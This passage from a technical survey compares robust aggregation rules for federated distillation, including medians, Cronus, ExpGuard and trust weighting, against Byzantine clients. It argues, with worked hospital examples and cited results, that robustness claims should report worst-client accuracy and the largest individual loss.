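A server can limit the damage from false predictions through robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule whose result a minority of clients can't move as far. Without correct labels, the server can only compare clients with one another, so the usual rules give more weight to predictions that resemble the others. This reduces the influence of attackers whose predictions stand out, but it can also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual predictions.

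The ten hospitals from the earlier example show both effects. On a scan of the rare disease R, the seven non-specialists gave probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for R, S and T, the specialist gave (1, 0, 0), and the two Byzantine hospitals gave (0, 1, 0). Under plain averaging, the attack changed the label from R to S.

### Medians and votes

To compute a coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' probabilities for each class separately and takes the middle value. These medians may not sum to 1. Roux and colleagues give the example of three clients who send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). The three medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9. The server can renormalise them by dividing each by 0.9, which gives (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). A trimmed mean also treats each class separately, but drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

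The geometric median of the clients' soft labels is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Each soft label pulls on the median with the same force from any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a more extreme prediction in the same direction. If more than half the clients send the same soft label, the geometric median is that label, whatever the others send.

In plurality voting, each client names only its top class and the class with the most votes wins.

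For the scan of R, both medians give (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), because seven of the ten hospitals sent exactly that. R wins the plurality vote by eight to two, so all three rules undo the attack. A 10% trimmed mean doesn't, because it drops only one of the two false votes for S, and S still wins by about 0.45 to 0.36. To be sure of removing all the false votes, the server has to trim a share from each end at least as large as the attackers' share of the clients.

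The medians restore the right label but lose the specialist's knowledge. They favor R by only 0.05, whereas the average of the eight honest hospitals favored it by 0.17. The medians match the non-specialists' own prediction, so those hospitals learn nothing new about R.

### Filtering out distant predictions

Cronus, the method of Chang and colleagues, discards suspicious predictions and averages the rest. For each public example, the server computes the average prediction and the covariance matrix, which records how the clients' probabilities for each pair of classes vary together. It uses the matrix to find the direction in which the predictions vary most, discards the predictions farthest from the average along that direction, and repeats the process. The reasoning is that attackers who push the average in one direction also increase the variance in that direction.

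In the theoretical version, the server stops once the largest variance is below a threshold. With enough clients, the result then has a 90% probability of differing from the true mean by at most a constant times σ√α, where σ² is the largest variance of honest predictions in any direction. Unlike the bound for the coordinate-wise median, this bound doesn't grow with the number of classes, but it does grow when heterogeneity makes honest clients disagree more.

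The published threshold is 9, but the variance of soft labels in any direction can't exceed 0.5, so the server would never discard a prediction unless it rescaled the predictions first. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues use a simpler version with two passes, each of which discards a share α/2 of the predictions. This version discards predictions even when every client is honest. With 15 attackers and 16 honest clients, it discards more than two fifths of all predictions.

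Suppose the server in the hospital example uses two passes and correctly assumes that 20% of the hospitals are Byzantine, so that each pass discards one prediction. In the first pass, the non-specialists lie 0.09 from the average along the direction of greatest variance, the attackers 0.68 and the specialist 0.72. The specialist is furthest away because the two attackers together pull the average towards themselves. The server discards the specialist in the first pass and one attacker in the second. The remaining eight predictions average (0.35, 0.43, 0.22), which favors S by slightly more than the plain average did.

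If the server assumed 40% instead, it would discard the specialist, both attackers and one non-specialist. The label would be R again, but it would no longer reflect the specialist's knowledge.

### Carrying a client's record across rounds

The rules so far judge every example separately. ExpGuard, which Roux and colleagues propose, gives each client a weight that depends on all its predictions in the current and earlier rounds. They combine it with a filter that measures distances as Cronus does but doesn't discard anything. The filter adds up each client's distances over the public examples to get an outlier score. The server then updates the weight,

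new weight = old weight × exp(−outlier score)

and uses the new weights to average the clients' predictions.

This rule treats the specialist better if it is unusual only on R. Suppose the outlier score is the average distance per scan, R makes up 1% of the public scans, and the honest hospitals all give the same predictions on the rest. On a typical scan of a common disease, they assign a probability of 0.80 to the right disease, 0.12 to its closest rival and 0.08 to a third, while the attackers vote for the rival. Each attacker's distance on such a scan is 0.95, compared with 0.24 for each honest hospital.

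If nobody's predictions change over ten rounds, each attacker ends with about 0.08% of a non-specialist's weight, and the specialist ends with 94% of it. The shared label for R is then close to the honest average, because the attackers' false predictions on the common diseases lower their weight on R as well.

Attackers who lie only about R avoid this. Their predictions look normal on 99% of scans and are slightly less extreme than the specialist's on the remaining 1%. They keep about 94% of a non-specialist's weight, and the label becomes S.

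### Results with similar clients

Roux and colleagues tested these rules against the three attacks described earlier, again with nine Byzantine clients among twenty. On CINIC-10, the server's model reached these accuracies:

| Attack | Plain averaging | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Random label flipping | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
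| Loss-maximisation | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Class-prior | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Under the class-prior attack, ExpGuard with filtering lost about one point compared with an all-honest federation. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under that attack was 68.4% with plain averaging, 74.5% with Cronus, 78.4% with the geometric median and 85.5% with ExpGuard. The gap between the geometric median and Cronus on CINIC-10 is less certain, because the standard deviations were 5.2 and 3.3 points.

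ExpGuard's record across rounds may not be what makes it work. Roux and colleagues also combined ExpGuard with the other three rules, and on CINIC-10 under the class-prior attack this made little difference. Plain averaging went from 45.9% to 45.8%, the geometric median from 71.2% to 71.9%, and Cronus from 65.9% to 66.1%. These figures don't support their claim that ExpGuard made all three rules significantly more resilient. Only the combination with filtering did much better, and without a result for the filter alone we can't tell how much the record contributes.

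Without an attack, all the rules performed about as well as plain averaging. An early version of the paper concludes from this that robust methods have no downside apart from a negligible amount of computation, but the experiments couldn't have shown whether robust rules discard a specialist's knowledge, because all the private data came from one distribution and no client was a specialist. Roux and colleagues themselves note that robust rules for combining parameters may disregard honest clients' data.

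### Attackers that stay within the honest range

These defences work less well when attackers avoid standing out. To disguise their attacks, Roux and colleagues had Byzantine clients copy honest predictions, as described earlier, a method they call HIPS. The table shows how this changed accuracy on CINIC-10, with every rule combined with ExpGuard:

| Rule | Class-prior, open → disguised | Loss-maximisation, open → disguised |
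|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 45.8% → 72.7% | 53.0% → 75.1% |
| Geometric median | 71.9% → 66.2% | 73.8% → 67.9% |
| Cronus | 66.1% → 65.7% | 71.2% → 67.5% |
| Filtering | 79.2% → 72.9% | 77.4% → 73.3% |

The disguise weakens the attack against plain averaging, which doesn't check for outliers, and strengthens it against the other three rules. The size of the effect depends on the task. Under ExpGuard with filtering only, disguising the class-prior attack lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.1% to 46.4% on CIFAR-100.

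A defence can do worse than no defence. Roux and colleagues seem to have swapped the headings for their Clothing1M and CIFAR-10 results, judging by their other tables. If so, plain averaging kept 63.4% accuracy on Clothing1M under the disguised class-prior attack, while the three defences kept between 54.8% and 57.7%. Plain averaging is still a poor choice for an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect, because the open version of the same attack reduced its accuracy to 33.7%.

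The geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to the clients' predictions, shows why copying works. When nine Byzantine clients copy one honest client, ten of the twenty predictions are identical. Moving away from the copied prediction adds at least as much distance to those ten as it removes from the other ten, so the geometric median is exactly the copied prediction. A plain average would give that prediction only half the weight.

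In these experiments, even the worst honest prediction was probably reasonable, because all the honest clients had similar data. Disguised attacks should do more damage when the data is heterogeneous, because attackers could then copy a client like the one without cats. Dhasade and colleagues found that corrupted predictions are more dangerous when honest clients disagree, which fits this expectation, although they studied combining the answers of finished models rather than training on those answers.

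Attackers can also avoid suspicion by moving the average. Chang and colleagues defeated two aggregation rules for parameter sharing that, like ExpGuard, give a client less weight the further it is from the average. One attacker sent extremely large values, and a second sent the average of everyone's values, including the first attacker's. The second attacker was then closest to the average and received almost all the weight.

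Soft labels make this much harder, because one client in twenty can shift the average by a distance of at most 0.07. But nine attackers could split the work, with some shifting the average and the others submitting predictions close to it. Roux and colleagues don't report testing ExpGuard against such an attack.

### What unusual clients lose without an attack

In the hospital example, the medians and the vote recovered R because the non-specialists already leaned slightly towards it. Suppose instead that they lean towards S and give (0.35, 0.40, 0.25). With no attackers, the plain average of the eight honest hospitals is (0.43, 0.35, 0.22), which still gives the right label, R, because the specialist is so certain. Both medians give S, and so does the vote, by seven to one.

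| Rule | Non-specialists lean to R, no attack | Same, two attackers | Non-specialists lean to S, no attack | Same, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | R | S | R | S |
| Either median, or plurality voting | R | R | S | S |
| Cronus, discarding one prediction per pass | R | S | S | S |
| ExpGuard with filtering, attackers lie about every scan | R | R | R | R |
| ExpGuard with filtering, attackers lie only about R | R | S | R | S |

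The medians and the vote protect knowledge that most clients share. When only the specialist can recognise R, both methods discard the specialist's knowledge, which they were meant to protect, and produce the same wrong label that the attackers wanted. This happens in every round, whether or not anybody attacks.

ExpGuard does well in the table because the specialist agrees with the others on everything except R. But a client that is unusual on many examples loses its influence quickly. If an honest client's outlier score is 0.5 higher than the others' in every round, each round multiplies its relative weight by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. After ten rounds, its weight is e^−5, or about 0.7%, of another client's. In a federation of twenty clients, its contribution to the shared label falls from 5% to about 0.035%.

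A difference of 0.5 doesn't require extreme behavior. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes, and nineteen clients classify every image correctly with complete confidence. A twentieth client has never seen four of the classes. It classifies images from the other six correctly but confidently assigns images from those four to a wrong class. Its average distance exceeds the others' by 0.51.

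The server has good reason to ignore this client on the four classes. But ExpGuard gives each client one weight for all classes, so it also ignores this client on the six classes the client knows. If only this client could recognise one of those six, the other clients would lose their only good teacher for that class. In the server-model scheme, the client would also receive a final model that had probably never learned that class.

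The client also does not recover its weight when its score improves. If its score is 0.5 too high for five rounds and normal for the next five, it still ends with about 8% of another client's weight. To catch up, it would have to look less unusual than the others.

How severe these penalties are depends on the scale of the scores. In the early version of the paper, which calls the method FilterExp, the outlier score is the sum of the distances over all public examples, not their average. With the 90,000 public images for CINIC-10, a difference of 0.5 in this sum would be about 0.000006 per image. Almost any honest client would differ from the others by more than that, so the server would exclude most honest clients after one round.

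Using averages makes the rule more tolerant of both honest clients and attackers. With nine Byzantine clients among twenty, all sending the same false prediction, an attacker's average distance can be at most 0.14 greater than that of honest clients who agree with one another. Such attackers could behave honestly for nine rounds, lie in the tenth, and still have at least 87% of an honest client's weight. The last round matters in the protocol of Roux and colleagues because the server trains its final model from scratch on that round's labels.

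The weighted averaging of Kovalchuk and colleagues, described earlier, does roughly the opposite of these defences. It would give the specialist more weight on scans of R even if every other client disagreed, but it would also give more weight to a Byzantine client that falsely claimed the same expertise.

### A median tested on skewed data

Reguieg and colleagues provide some evidence on how robust rules perform when clients' data differ. They tested FedEMA-Distill, in which the server trains a central model on the clients' combined predictions and then smooths its parameters by adding 10% of the new values to 90% of the previous smoothed values. The test used CIFAR-10 at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, with 25% of clients malicious, some flipping labels and others sending random predictions.

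| Rule | Accuracy with 25% attackers |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median, renormalised | 78.0% |
| 10% trimmed mean, renormalised | 77.5% |

Without attackers, the method reached 80.4%, so the median lost only 2.4 points despite very uneven data. This is evidence that a median can preserve most of the accuracy even when clients differ. But it doesn't rule out harm to rare classes, because each figure is the overall accuracy of one model.

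The success of the 10% trimmed mean is surprising. With twenty predictions for an image, it would drop the two highest and two lowest values for each class. If five attackers all promoted the same class, three of their values would still be among the sixteen averaged for that class. The attackers in this test may have been easier to resist because their random predictions didn't all favor the same class. Reguieg and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks and that adaptive ones remain an open problem.

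The method description also leaves unclear what the median was taken over. In each round on CIFAR-10, the server selects 20 of the 100 clients and divides the 10,000 public images evenly among them, so each client labels 500 images and each image receives only one prediction. The mean and median of a single prediction are both that prediction, so all three rules would produce the same shared labels and leave every false prediction in place.

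The 28-point difference between averaging and the median is therefore impossible under this arrangement, so several clients must have labelled each image in the attack test, although the paper doesn't say so. The reported upload size also suggests that clients labelled some of the same images. With ten classes and two bytes per probability, predictions for 500 images take 10 kilobytes, but the paper reports 90 kilobytes per client per round. That would be enough for about 4,500 images per client, or nine predictions per image.

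Reguieg and colleagues also report that, in the attack-free test mentioned earlier, their method raised the worst client's accuracy by about 10 points and reduced the standard deviation between clients from roughly 18 points to 15. They don't name the method used for the 10-point comparison, and they attribute the improvement to smoothing the server's model, not to the median. The result therefore doesn't show that robust aggregation protects the worst-off honest client.

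Two practical recommendations in the paper also conflict with its defense. Reguieg and colleagues suggest plain averaging for the first couple of rounds, which leaves those rounds unprotected. They also describe the method as compatible with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' predictions. The server can't calculate a median, filter clients or record their behavior from a sum alone, so an operator may have to choose between hiding individual predictions and defending against false ones.

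### Letting each client decide whom to trust

A single set of shared labels can't suit both a specialist and clients with ordinary data. In the client-model scheme, each client can instead weigh the others' predictions for itself. *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, 2023) proposes a method in which all clients send their soft labels directly to one another. Each client compares every other client's predictions with its own, using cosine similarity, which for soft labels ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical predictions. It averages each client's similarity over the public examples, optionally giving some examples more weight, then divides each average by the sum of the averages to get trust weights. It then trains on its private data and on public examples labelled with its own trust-weighted average of the predictions.

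Suppose the attackers in the original hospital example lie about every scan, and every scan has equal weight. A non-specialist hospital would trust each attacker about 15% as much as it trusts another honest hospital. Its label for R would then favor R over S by about 0.46 to 0.33, almost as much as in an honest collaboration. As with ExpGuard, this protection fails if the attackers lie only about R, because the hospital would trust them based on their predictions for all the other scans.

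A client's trust is also unreliable where its own model is wrong. The client without cats gives a photograph of a cat the soft label (0.03, 0.90, 0.07), which has a similarity of 0.38 to an informed client's label (0.72, 0.27, 0.01). An attacker who sends the mistaken label back has a similarity of 1. On such photographs, the client most in need of help would trust the attacker more than twice as much as it trusts the informed client.

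Fan and colleagues prove that all clients eventually agree on the labels for the public examples if every client gives every other client some trust. The proof assumes that the models are flexible enough to fit both their private data and the agreed labels, and that the correct label for an example doesn't depend on which client has it. They regard agreement as the goal and show that the trust weights can reduce the influence of poor models, but the agreed label may still be wrong for a specialist.

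Their proof also assumes that every client updates its predictions, which a Byzantine client may not do. Suppose that all honest clients give "cat" a probability of 0.90, that one attacker always gives it 0, and that each honest client places 1% of its trust in the attacker. If nothing else changes, the honest probability falls by 1% per round, to 0.81 after ten rounds and 0.45 after 69. The honest clients would gradually come to agree with the attacker because it is the only client that never updates. In practice, correctly labelled private data would slow this down, but it would do little for clients whose data includes no examples of cats.

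FedMosaic, described earlier, avoids some of these problems because each client can give less weight to shared labels that don't suit it. The server doesn't need to identify attackers, and the method doesn't penalise a client for being unusual.

But a client that ignores the shared labels gives up the benefit of collaborating. Under an attack on the whole public dataset, clients with plenty of private data would lose little by training alone, while clients with very little would be left with the poor models they joined to improve. A specialist that ignores the labels to protect itself also does nothing to correct them for the other seven hospitals. In the server-model scheme, no client can choose to ignore the shared labels during training.

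## The argument for worst-client accuracy and the objections to it

Judging robustness by an average is sometimes a matter of definition. He, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *FedAA*, call one model more robust than another if it has the higher mean accuracy across honest clients under a given attack. They treat differences between clients as a separate property, fairness, and measure it by the standard deviation of the clients' test losses. The argument against relying on the mean has five steps:

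1. Each client uses the model it receives.
2. A client that ends up worse off than when training alone has reason to leave.
3. Attacks and defences can concentrate the loss on a few clients.
4. A mean over clients cannot show this.
5. So a claim that a system is robust needs a figure for the worst-off client.

### Using the model and leaving

In the client-model scheme, each client usually depends on its own model, so a high average accuracy doesn't help a hospital whose model fails. One exception is FedCC, which answers each query with all the clients' models together. In the server-model scheme, a client may train the shared model further on its private data, so its final accuracy can be higher than that of the model it received.

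A client can also keep a copy of the model it trained alone and go back to it if collaboration produces a worse one. This would limit each client's loss to time and effort, but only if the client notices that its model got worse. With 100 test examples and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so the client could easily miss a five-point drop. For classes missing from its private data, it may have no test examples.

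Economic models of federated learning usually assume that clients leave when collaboration isn't worthwhile. In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023), a client joins only if its gain over a locally trained model exceeds its private cost of taking part. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a similar threshold, which also reflects privacy preferences and energy budgets, and concedes that nobody can observe these thresholds directly in a deployed system. Both papers assume this behavior without testing it. A real client might leave despite gaining two points of accuracy because the gain isn't worth the trouble, or stay despite a loss because it has signed a contract.

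Clients with unusual data have the most reason to hesitate before collaborating. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) derives upper bounds on a client's expected error when it trains alone and when it collaborates, and the bound for collaborating gets worse as the client's data become less typical. Training alone can also give better average accuracy. On DomainNet, Abourayya and colleagues report 84.6% accuracy for training alone and between 31.0% and 80.6% for six existing federated methods. Only their own method did better, at 87.4%.

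The client with the lowest accuracy isn't always the one with the most reason to leave. A client that gets 60% accuracy in the federation and would get 50% alone benefits from staying, while a client that gets 80% and would get 85% alone would do better to leave. The argument therefore supports reporting the smallest gain any client gets over training alone. Worst-client accuracy is a good substitute only when clients would do about equally well alone.

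A departure can also hurt the clients that remain. Malkani (2026) studied small groups of hospitals that share parameter updates in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* When the largest of four hospitals was absent from a system for predicting heart disease, accuracy for the others fell by 15.0 to 19.1 points, depending on the aggregation rule. When the largest of six skin-lesion centres was absent, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 10.4 points. The absent hospitals held 41% and 53% of the training data, respectively, so a smaller client's departure would probably matter less, unless it was the only client with data on some class.

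### Losses that fall on a few clients

The earlier calculations explain how an attack could flip the labels of rare classes and leave common ones intact. Direct evidence that attacks can concentrate losses comes from parameter sharing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested several methods with 100 honest clients, of which ten took part in each round alongside four attackers. One method was Ditto, in which each client trains a personal model that stays close to a shared one. On CIFAR-10 it gave these results, averaged over five runs:

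| Attack on Ditto | Overall accuracy | Worst-tenth accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Magnitude scaling (an honest update, multiplied by five) | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| ALIE (updates that stay within honest clients' normal variation) | 75.2% | 36.0% |
| Sign flipping (the reverse of the honest average) | 75.1% | 24.6% |

The three attacks had similar effects on overall accuracy, but magnitude scaling lowered the accuracy of the worst-off ten clients by about 5 points, while sign flipping lowered it by 44. The standard deviations between runs were 3 to 6 points, too small to explain the difference. The overall figure is a global test accuracy, which may not equal the mean of the clients' own scores. Ditto shares parameters instead of predictions, but each client ends with its own model, as in the client-model scheme, so similar results are plausible in that scheme.

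Some attackers aim for this effect. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) studies banks that train a shared model while a malicious bank tries to make it treat demographic groups unequally. The attacker keeps accuracy close to normal so that defences based on accuracy don't detect the attack. The paper cites an earlier attack in which a single malicious client increased the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions by up to 90%.

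These attacks divide people by group, not by client, but a client's customers can all belong to one group. Suppose two groups of customers, one with four fifths of the total, and a model that is right for 80% of each. An attack raises accuracy to 90% for the larger group and lowers it to 40% for the smaller one. Overall accuracy is still 80%, but a bank that serves only the smaller group gets half as many correct predictions as before.

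Defences can also concentrate losses. Malkani found that medians and similar rules, when they ignore the hospitals' sizes, give the least influence to whichever hospital sends the most atypical updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart-disease data, but the rules tended to discount larger hospitals in the breast-cancer and skin-lesion data. An operator therefore can't find the client at risk by looking for the one with the least data. A client with less influence doesn't necessarily get a less accurate model.

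The mean is still useful. Reporting the central model's accuracy on a common test set is enough if researchers claim only that the model keeps that accuracy. They need to report the worst-off client's accuracy when they claim that the system is robust for its participants.

### Noise in the lowest score

Each client's score on a finite test has some random error, so the lowest of many scores tends to come from an unlucky client. Suppose twenty clients all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each tests its model on 100 examples of its own. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The lowest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-client accuracy is about 72.5%, or 7.5 points below the true accuracy of every client.

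The same calculation for other numbers of clients and test examples gives:

| Clients, all truly at 80% | Expected lowest score, 100 examples each | Expected worst tenth, 100 examples each | Expected lowest score, 1,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72.5% | 73.4% | 77.6% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 73.1% | 76.8% |
| 1,000 | 67.0% | 73.0% | 75.9% |

(The normal approximation makes the lowest scores slightly too high, especially with many clients.)

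Larger test sets are the best remedy. Worst-tenth accuracy helps in large federations because it hardly changes as the number of clients grows, but it is still about seven points too low with 100 test examples per client. With twenty clients, it is barely better than the minimum.

Researchers can also avoid the bias by using half of each client's test examples to find the worst client and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the example above, the measured accuracy would average 80%, as it should, but its standard error would be 5.7 points because it uses only 50 examples.

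A confidence interval around the lowest of twenty clients' scores has to account for how that score was selected. A simple method is to give each client a 99.75% interval, so that all twenty intervals contain the true accuracies at least 95% of the time. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 80%, each interval is about ±12 points. A lowest score of 60% would then be evidence of a real difference, but 72% would not. Noise of this size also can't explain the 30.7% accuracy that Naseer and Shoaib found for one client in a federation with a mean of 80.8%.

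The spread between clients has the same problem. In the example, the measured spread would be about 4 points even though the true spread is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) study this problem in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* for models that serve different social groups. On a real dataset, they found significant differences between groups with the usual estimators, but not after correcting for the estimators' bias. A rough version of the correction subtracts the variance that noise alone would produce. A measured spread of 5 points with a standard error of 4 would then suggest a true spread of √(25 − 16), or 3 points.

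Larger test sets are not always available. The Swiss hospital in Malkani's heart-disease data has 16 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by more than 6 points. Its accuracy with the standard FedAvg method and no attackers was 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points over five runs. In the breast-cancer data, Malkani leaves Europe and Canada out of the figure for the worst region because fewer than three patients in each test set died, which is too few to judge predictions of survival. This makes statistical sense, but Canada is the smallest region. If researchers drop every client with too little test data, they may drop the clients that depend most on collaboration.

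### A client that was weak to begin with

The worst client might do badly without any attack because its data are scarce or its cases are difficult, so researchers need a run without attackers for comparison. That run has to leave the attackers out instead of making them honest, and Malkani's experiments show how much this matters. Malkani compares three runs: one with every hospital honest, one without a particular hospital, and one in which that hospital attacks. In the run without it, the software still draws the random numbers that the missing hospital would have used, so the other hospitals process their data in the same order as in the other two runs.

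When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, most of the fall in accuracy under rules that ignore size came from losing its honest data. The attack itself lowered accuracy by only a further 2.3 to 3.8 points. On the heart-disease data, the attack itself changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points, but someone who compared it only with the all-honest run would have attributed a fall of 15 points or more to the attacker.

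Rules that give more weight to hospitals with more data, by contrast, lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack itself when the largest skin-lesion centre was malicious. That centre has 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median always equals its update, whatever the other five centres send. A limit on the fraction of malicious clients gives no protection here, because one client in six has more than half of the weight.

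Malkani applies this decomposition to overall performance, but the same three runs would work for each client separately. The result would show whether a better defence could help a client. It wouldn't change whether the client should leave, because a client that does better alone has the same reason to leave whether attackers or honest partners are the cause.

### A large loss that the minimum misses

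If an attack lowers one client's accuracy from 95% to 76% while another stays at 75%, the minimum is 75% both before and after the attack. With twenty clients, the mean falls by less than a point, so neither figure shows the 19-point loss.

The remedy is to report the largest individual loss, the biggest fall in any honest client's accuracy between the run without attackers and the run with them:

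largest individual loss = the largest value of (Aᵢ without attack − Aᵢ under attack)

Testing both models on the same examples reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose the attack changes no client's true accuracy, but turns right answers wrong on 10% of examples and wrong answers right on another 10%. With 100 examples per client, the standard error of the change is 4.5 points, so the largest apparent loss among twenty clients would average about 8 points. With 1,000 examples per client, that loss would average 2.6 points. Training is also random, so researchers should repeat both runs several times with the same division of the data and average each client's losses before taking the largest.

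### Protecting the minimum at the others' expense

A system can raise its worst-client accuracy slightly while greatly lowering the accuracy of every other client. If nineteen clients have 85% accuracy and one has 60%, the mean is 83.75%. A defence that gave all twenty clients 61% would raise the minimum by one point but lower the mean by almost 23 points. A report therefore needs to include both worst-client accuracy and the mean.

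Clients also differ in how many people they serve. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by one percentage point at each of nineteen large hospitals and raises it by 26 points at a small clinic. If each hospital diagnoses 10,000 patients a year and the clinic diagnoses 100, the defence causes 1,900 additional errors and prevents 26, so patients as a whole are worse off. The argument for worst-client accuracy concerns whether each participant has reason to take part, not how to weigh one hospital's patients against another's.

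Another option is to count the clients that gain. *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2022) proposes MaxFL, which trains a shared model to satisfy as many clients as possible. This count relates directly to each client's decision to stay or leave, and a defence can't improve it by making accuracy equally bad for every client. But a client that loses one point counts the same as one that loses forty, so the count can't replace the largest loss as a measure.

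### When nobody knows who is honest

The operator of a real federation can't tell which clients to exclude, and a malicious client could report an accuracy of 0% to make a working defence look bad. This is a problem for monitoring real federations, but not for simulations, which are the basis for most claims of robustness.

If honest clients report their accuracy truthfully and at most m clients are malicious, the operator can still bound the lowest honest accuracy. It is at least the lowest reported score and at most the score ranked m + 1 from the bottom, because at least one of the m + 1 lowest-scoring clients must be honest. For example, if at most two of twenty clients are malicious and the lowest three scores are 20%, 41% and 66%, the operator knows only that the worst honest client's accuracy is between 20% and 66%.

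The operator could avoid relying on reports by testing models on trusted data. Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026), in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, assume the server has a small labelled sample from each client's own distribution, for example 0.5% of the size of the client's dataset. The server uses this sample to decide how much weight to give the processed data each client sends. With these samples, their defence works even when most clients are unreliable. But for a client with 1,000 records, 0.5% is five examples, far too few to measure its accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such samples may be infeasible to obtain, and clients that joined to keep their data private may refuse to provide them.

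When the clients are phones, even recording each one's accuracy may be impossible. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, note that federations of devices can have millions of clients, which typically have no lasting identifier and may take part only once. Collaborations between organisations usually have far fewer clients, most of which take part in most rounds. Monitoring the worst-off client is much more realistic there, and each organisation can compare the shared model with its own.

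### False claims of high loss

If researchers judge systems by worst-client accuracy, designers will try to improve it, even though reporting it doesn't require anyone to train for it. They usually do this by giving more influence to clients with high losses, so an attacker can gain influence by appearing to have a high loss.

*FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) describes this conflict for corrupted data. Its method builds on the tilted loss, (1/t) · log(average of e^(t · loss)). A positive t gives more weight to the largest losses, which helps clients that are doing badly, while a negative t gives them less weight, which protects against outliers. If nineteen clients have a loss of 0.5 and one reports 3.0, setting t to 1 gives that client 39% of the total weight, whether it has rare data or is lying.

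FUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, tries to protect high-loss clients without letting attackers exploit that protection. It builds on q-fair federated learning, in which each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 1, as in the main experiments, a client with three times the loss has three times the influence. The server receives only the product, so it can't directly distinguish an update that is large because the client's loss is high from one that the client has inflated.

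The server in FUSE has 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. In every round, it uses them to calculate the update that each class alone would produce. If clients differ only in their mix of classes, an honest update should be roughly a sum of these class updates with no negative coefficients. The server finds the closest such sum for each client's update. It first rejects clients whose coefficients add up to more than 2.5 times the median, which suggests an inflated loss. It then rejects the updates that fit worst, until the total rejected equals the presumed number of malicious clients. Finally, it combines the remaining updates and adjusts the step size.

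Sun and colleagues tested FUSE against seven attacks on four datasets and report worst-tenth accuracy throughout. For each run they took the lowest accuracy under any attack, then averaged over the runs:

| Dataset | FUSE, overall | FUSE, worst tenth | Strongest other method, overall | Same method, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 30.5% |
| MNIST | 92.4% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 79.6% |
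| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 78.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% | 50.2% |
| AG News | 77.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 48.2% |

The magnitude-scaling attack most resembles a false claim of high loss, because the attackers copy the update of the honest client with the highest loss and multiply it by five. On CIFAR-10, it lowered worst-tenth accuracy under plain q-fair learning from 67.3% to 32.3%, although one of the five runs didn't finish. Under FUSE, worst-tenth accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.7%.

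This attack did not harm H-nobs, an earlier defence that discards the largest updates. But across all seven attacks on CIFAR-10, H-nobs rejected 35% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses, whom q-fair learning is meant to help. FUSE rejected 0.2% of these clients' updates on CIFAR-10, but on AG News it rejected 9.7% overall and 68% under the worst attack.

These results show that a system can favor high-loss clients and still resist several strong attacks, but FUSE depends on the server having trusted examples and the exact number of attackers. When the server was configured for four attackers on MNIST but there were none, it rejected honest clients, and the share of their loss-weighted influence that it kept fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. An attack designed to pass both checks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

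The rejection rule may explain why such an attack works. Suppose ten honest clients have equal losses, and four attackers each report a loss 2.5 times as large and send updates that fit the class updates better than some honest clients' updates do. The server would reject four honest clients instead of the attackers, who would then have 10/16, or 62.5%, of the remaining influence.

FUSE also uses parameter updates rather than predictions, so its results don't apply directly to federated distillation. Soft labels sum to 1, so a client can't inflate them. But a server that weighted predictions by client-reported losses would give clients the same opportunity to make false claims, and it couldn't use FUSE's checks, which rely on the structure of parameter updates.

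Rewarding low scores has a similar weakness, as Fairis, the defence proposed by Trivedi and colleagues, shows. Fairis weights each client by η − F, where F is the gap in the model's true positive rate between groups and η is slightly above 1. With η at 1.01, an attacker with a gap of 0.85 gets about 9% of the total weight if the other two clients are honest and each have a gap of 0.22. If the attacker falsely reported a gap of zero, it would get 39%. Trivedi and colleagues assume that clients report the gap honestly and state that forged scores are outside their threat model.

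### Two defences and the figures to report

A made-up example shows which figures a report needs. Ten honest clients would each have 70% accuracy if they trained alone. Under the same attack, defence A gives nine of them 84% and the tenth 45%, while defence B gives nine of them 80% and the tenth 71%.

| Figure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| Worst-client accuracy | 45% | 71% |
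| Clients below training alone | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest gain over training alone | −25 points | +1 point |

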